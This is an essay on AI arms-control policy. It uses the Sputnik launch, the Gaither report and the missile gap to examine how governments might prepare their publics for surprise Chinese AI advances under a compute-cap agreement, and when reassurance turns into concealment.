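The Soviet launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 stunned the American public and press but not the government, according to the CIA's *Sputnik* (2017). The agency had alerted Eisenhower to the Soviet programme from 1955, and in June 1957 it reported that a launch was imminent (CIA). Voice of America reported that the formal estimate in December 1955 was that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by 1958, and that in March 1957 it was that the Soviet Union could do so before the end of that year. The CIA has an interest in showing that it gave good warning, but these estimates support its account.

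The public had some warning too. Both governments had announced in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites, and a Soviet magazine had published Sputnik's radio frequencies in advance. As with DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the evidence was available, but few people outside the field paid attention.

Eisenhower also had a private reason to welcome the launch. He wanted to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union, and Moscow implicitly accepted that national airspace ended below orbit when it sent Sputnik over other countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Declassified Papers Show US Won Sputnik Race After All* describes this as one of his administration's secret strategic goals, so he could hardly use it to reassure anyone.

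On 9 October, Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". His chief of staff mocked the idea of an "outer space basketball game". These remarks soon looked complacent. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite carrying a dog, and on 6 December the rocket for the first American attempt exploded on its launch pad.

The United States put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, but this "calmed no one", write Ryan and Keeley in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. They say the press disregarded the president and wrongly reported that the CIA had failed to give warning, a story that many people still repeat. Surveys from the time suggest that ordinary Americans were less alarmed than journalists and politicians, as Donald Michael argued in *The Beginning of the Space Age and American Public Opinion* (1960), but it was the politicians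 who held hearings and voted for more spending.

### The Gaither report and the missile gap

In the spring of 1957, Eisenhower asked a committee of outside experts to study fallout shelters. Under its first chairman, the lawyer Rowan Gaither, the committee widened its study to American defence as a whole. Its report reached the president on 7 November, four days after the second Sputnik. It warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959, and it recommended spending about $44 billion more over five years.

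Eisenhower thought the proposals were excessive and kept the report secret. On 20 December the Washington Post published the main conclusions, which described the country as being in the gravest danger in its history. Members of Congress asked for the full text, but Eisenhower refused, so the public could not check the frightening summary against the report itself.

Official estimates added to the fear. That December, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, but in 1961 it had four. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", and Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

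### Why secret intelligence did not correct the belief

Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had not found large numbers of deployed missiles. But the flights violated Soviet airspace, and publishing the photographs would have meant admitting to them, so he had to ask the public to trust him without showing them the evidence.

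The secret evidence was also incomplete. The planes had photographed only part of the country, so Air Force analysts could argue that the missiles were somewhere else. The estimates did not fall to between 10 and 25 launchers until September 1961, after satellites had covered much more territory.

Private briefings did not settle the matter either. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic, took much higher figures to the head of the CIA. They came from a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile and would profit from a larger missile programme. The CIA disagreed with the figures, but Symington trusted his source and kept warning of a gap.

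In February 1961 Kennedy's Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. By the time McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced American superiority that October, Kennedy had already ordered more missiles.

Under an AI agreement, inspectors might establish that a rival had stayed under the compute cap, but confidentiality rules could prevent the government from telling the public how it knew. The parties should therefore decide before signing which findings inspectors will publish. Inspectors could publish a short statement that the records account for a model's compute without revealing much about how its developer trained it.

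### What governments can do beforehand

Each of the measures below has a plausible rationale, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

| Measure | Closest evidence | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regular estimates of rivals' progress | Existing estimates of the AI gap | That they calm legislators or investors |
| Predict that rivals will match particular results | Research on financial markets | That it works on voters |
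| Announce a rival's advance first | Announcements in 1949, 1964 and 2022 | How much the timing itself helped |
| Agree joint statements | None | Any effect on either public |
| Brief legislators | The missile gap, and arms control in the 1980s | That it works during a sudden alarm |

Researchers and government testers already estimate the gap between American and Chinese models, but Pew Research Center's figures suggest that their results have not reached most voters. Regular estimates may be more useful to journalists, investors and legislators' staff, who explain new models to everyone else. Each estimate should include a range and a record of past errors. Officials who publish ranges they expect to be right 80% of the time should expect about one in five to miss, and it is better to say so beforehand. A bad estimate can also do harm, as the December 1957 estimate did.

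A specific prediction is more useful than a general warning. Officials might say, for example, that a Chinese developer will probably match a named American model on a named test between March and June. The best support for this comes from finance, where Kenneth Kuttner (2001) found that market interest rates reacted strongly to unexpected changes in the Federal Reserve's target rate and hardly at all to expected ones. Investors may similarly have come to expect Chinese advances in AI, since Nvidia's share price initially fell much less after K3 than after R1.

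Vague predictions from an interested party probably don't help. Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) made such a prediction on 29 June, but K3 still alarmed Washington when it appeared 17 days later. Precise predictions have a drawback too, because telling Americans that China will soon catch up gives opponents of an agreement an argument before it is signed.

A government that announces a rival's advance first can explain it before anyone else does. Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in 1949 and kept most newspapers calm, though not Congress. In 1964 Dean Rusk warned that a Chinese nuclear test might be near. In early 2022 the United States published intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. This did not stop the invasion, but it made Russia's pretexts less believable and American warnings more credible. Other factors also influenced the public's reaction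 in all three cases.

With AI, a government could make the first announcement only if it knew about a model before its release, perhaps from embedded evaluators. The developer might then see the announcement as a leak of commercial secrets, and the rival government might see it as an accusation. An agreement could address these concerns by letting either side disclose a model's measured capability after 48 hours' notice, without describing the methods behind it.

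No study seems to have tested whether joint statements by rivals calm their publics. There is still a practical reason to draft one in advance, since Trump and Bessent gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting within days. It could confirm that a review has started and that limits and inspections remain in force, and give the date when results are due. It should not declare anyone compliant until inspectors have finished. Some Americans would distrust any statement that Beijing helped write, so an independent testing body should publish its own findings alongside it.

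Briefing legislators has a mixed record. Symington's case shows that a briefing may not persuade someone who already has another source. The Senate's experience with arms talks is more encouraging. In 1985 it set up a bipartisan group to follow the talks with the Soviet Union and meet the negotiators in Geneva, and in 1988 it approved the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. President Reagan's support and large Soviet concessions probably mattered more, but senators had at least been able to ask questions for years. A similar group for AI would need its own technical staff, so that members would not have to rely on company executives to interpret a surprise breakthrough.

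### How the Chinese official press describes DeepSeek moments

Chinese leaders would also have to explain an agreement at home, and the official press has given two accounts of what R1 meant. A Global Times article accepts the comparison with Sputnik. It presents R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as proof that Chinese developers can overcome American chip controls by using their computing power more efficiently, and says that nothing can stop them from doing so again. The article ends by asking whether Washington will keep building walls or start learning from its competitor.

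Two weeks later, and three days before K3's release, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the comparison as a product of "Cold War mentality". It argued that Sputnik had led to an arms race and rival blocs that kept technology to themselves, whereas the "DeepSeek Moment" reflected a Chinese tradition of harmony and shared benefit. It cited President Xi's calls for open scientific cooperation and his warnings against using technology to contain other countries.

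Both articles were in English and aimed largely at foreigners, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese citizens believe. They do suggest which terms Beijing would find hard to defend. If efficiency counts as a national achievement won despite American pressure, a rule that lowers the cap after a Chinese discovery will look like another attempt at containment. The rule would be easier to accept if it applied in the same way to American discoveries and the parties said so publicly from the start.

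The message of shared benefit could help sustain restraint. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran an experiment in China about a territorial dispute with Japan (*Can China Back Down?*, 2018). Respondents were more accepting of a leader who backed down if he appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation or to the economic cost of conflict. The Chinese government might defend an AI limit in similar terms. But the experiment was about a military crisis, and there seems to be no comparable evidence on how the Chinese public would react if an American company surged ahead while China held back.

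### When reassurance becomes concealment

The main objection to this is that a government trying to save an agreement has a motive to play down bad news. It may start by putting a rival's model in context and end by hiding how capable the model is. If the threat proves real, people will stop believing the government about everything else, including the agreement.

In late 1967 President Johnson's administration ran a campaign to persuade Americans that the Vietnam War was going well, and General William Westmoreland, the American commander, said the end was coming into view. In January 1968 communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam. The attacks failed militarily, but they badly damaged the administration's credibility because it had encouraged people to believe the enemy was near defeat.

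Eisenhower was broadly right about the missile gap, but his officials' jokes about Sputnik made them sound as if they did not understand it or were hiding something. A government can be honest about a threat without exaggerating it if it says what the rival has done, what the tests have not yet covered, and when the next results will come. It should not call a rival's model unimportant before anyone has tested it.

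The parties can also keep estimating separate from defending the agreement. An independent body could publish the estimates on fixed dates and state beforehand which findings would justify suspending the limits. Intelligence agencies would still have to keep some material secret to protect their sources. Opposition legislators should see that material too, since they have the least reason to help the government hide bad news.

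This kind of preparation will make some surprises worse. If the public has heard for years that rivals are advancing on schedule, people will be more alarmed, with good reason, when a model appears far ahead of the forecast. That is acceptable if the forecasts were honest, because a government should not be able to talk its citizens out of justified alarm.
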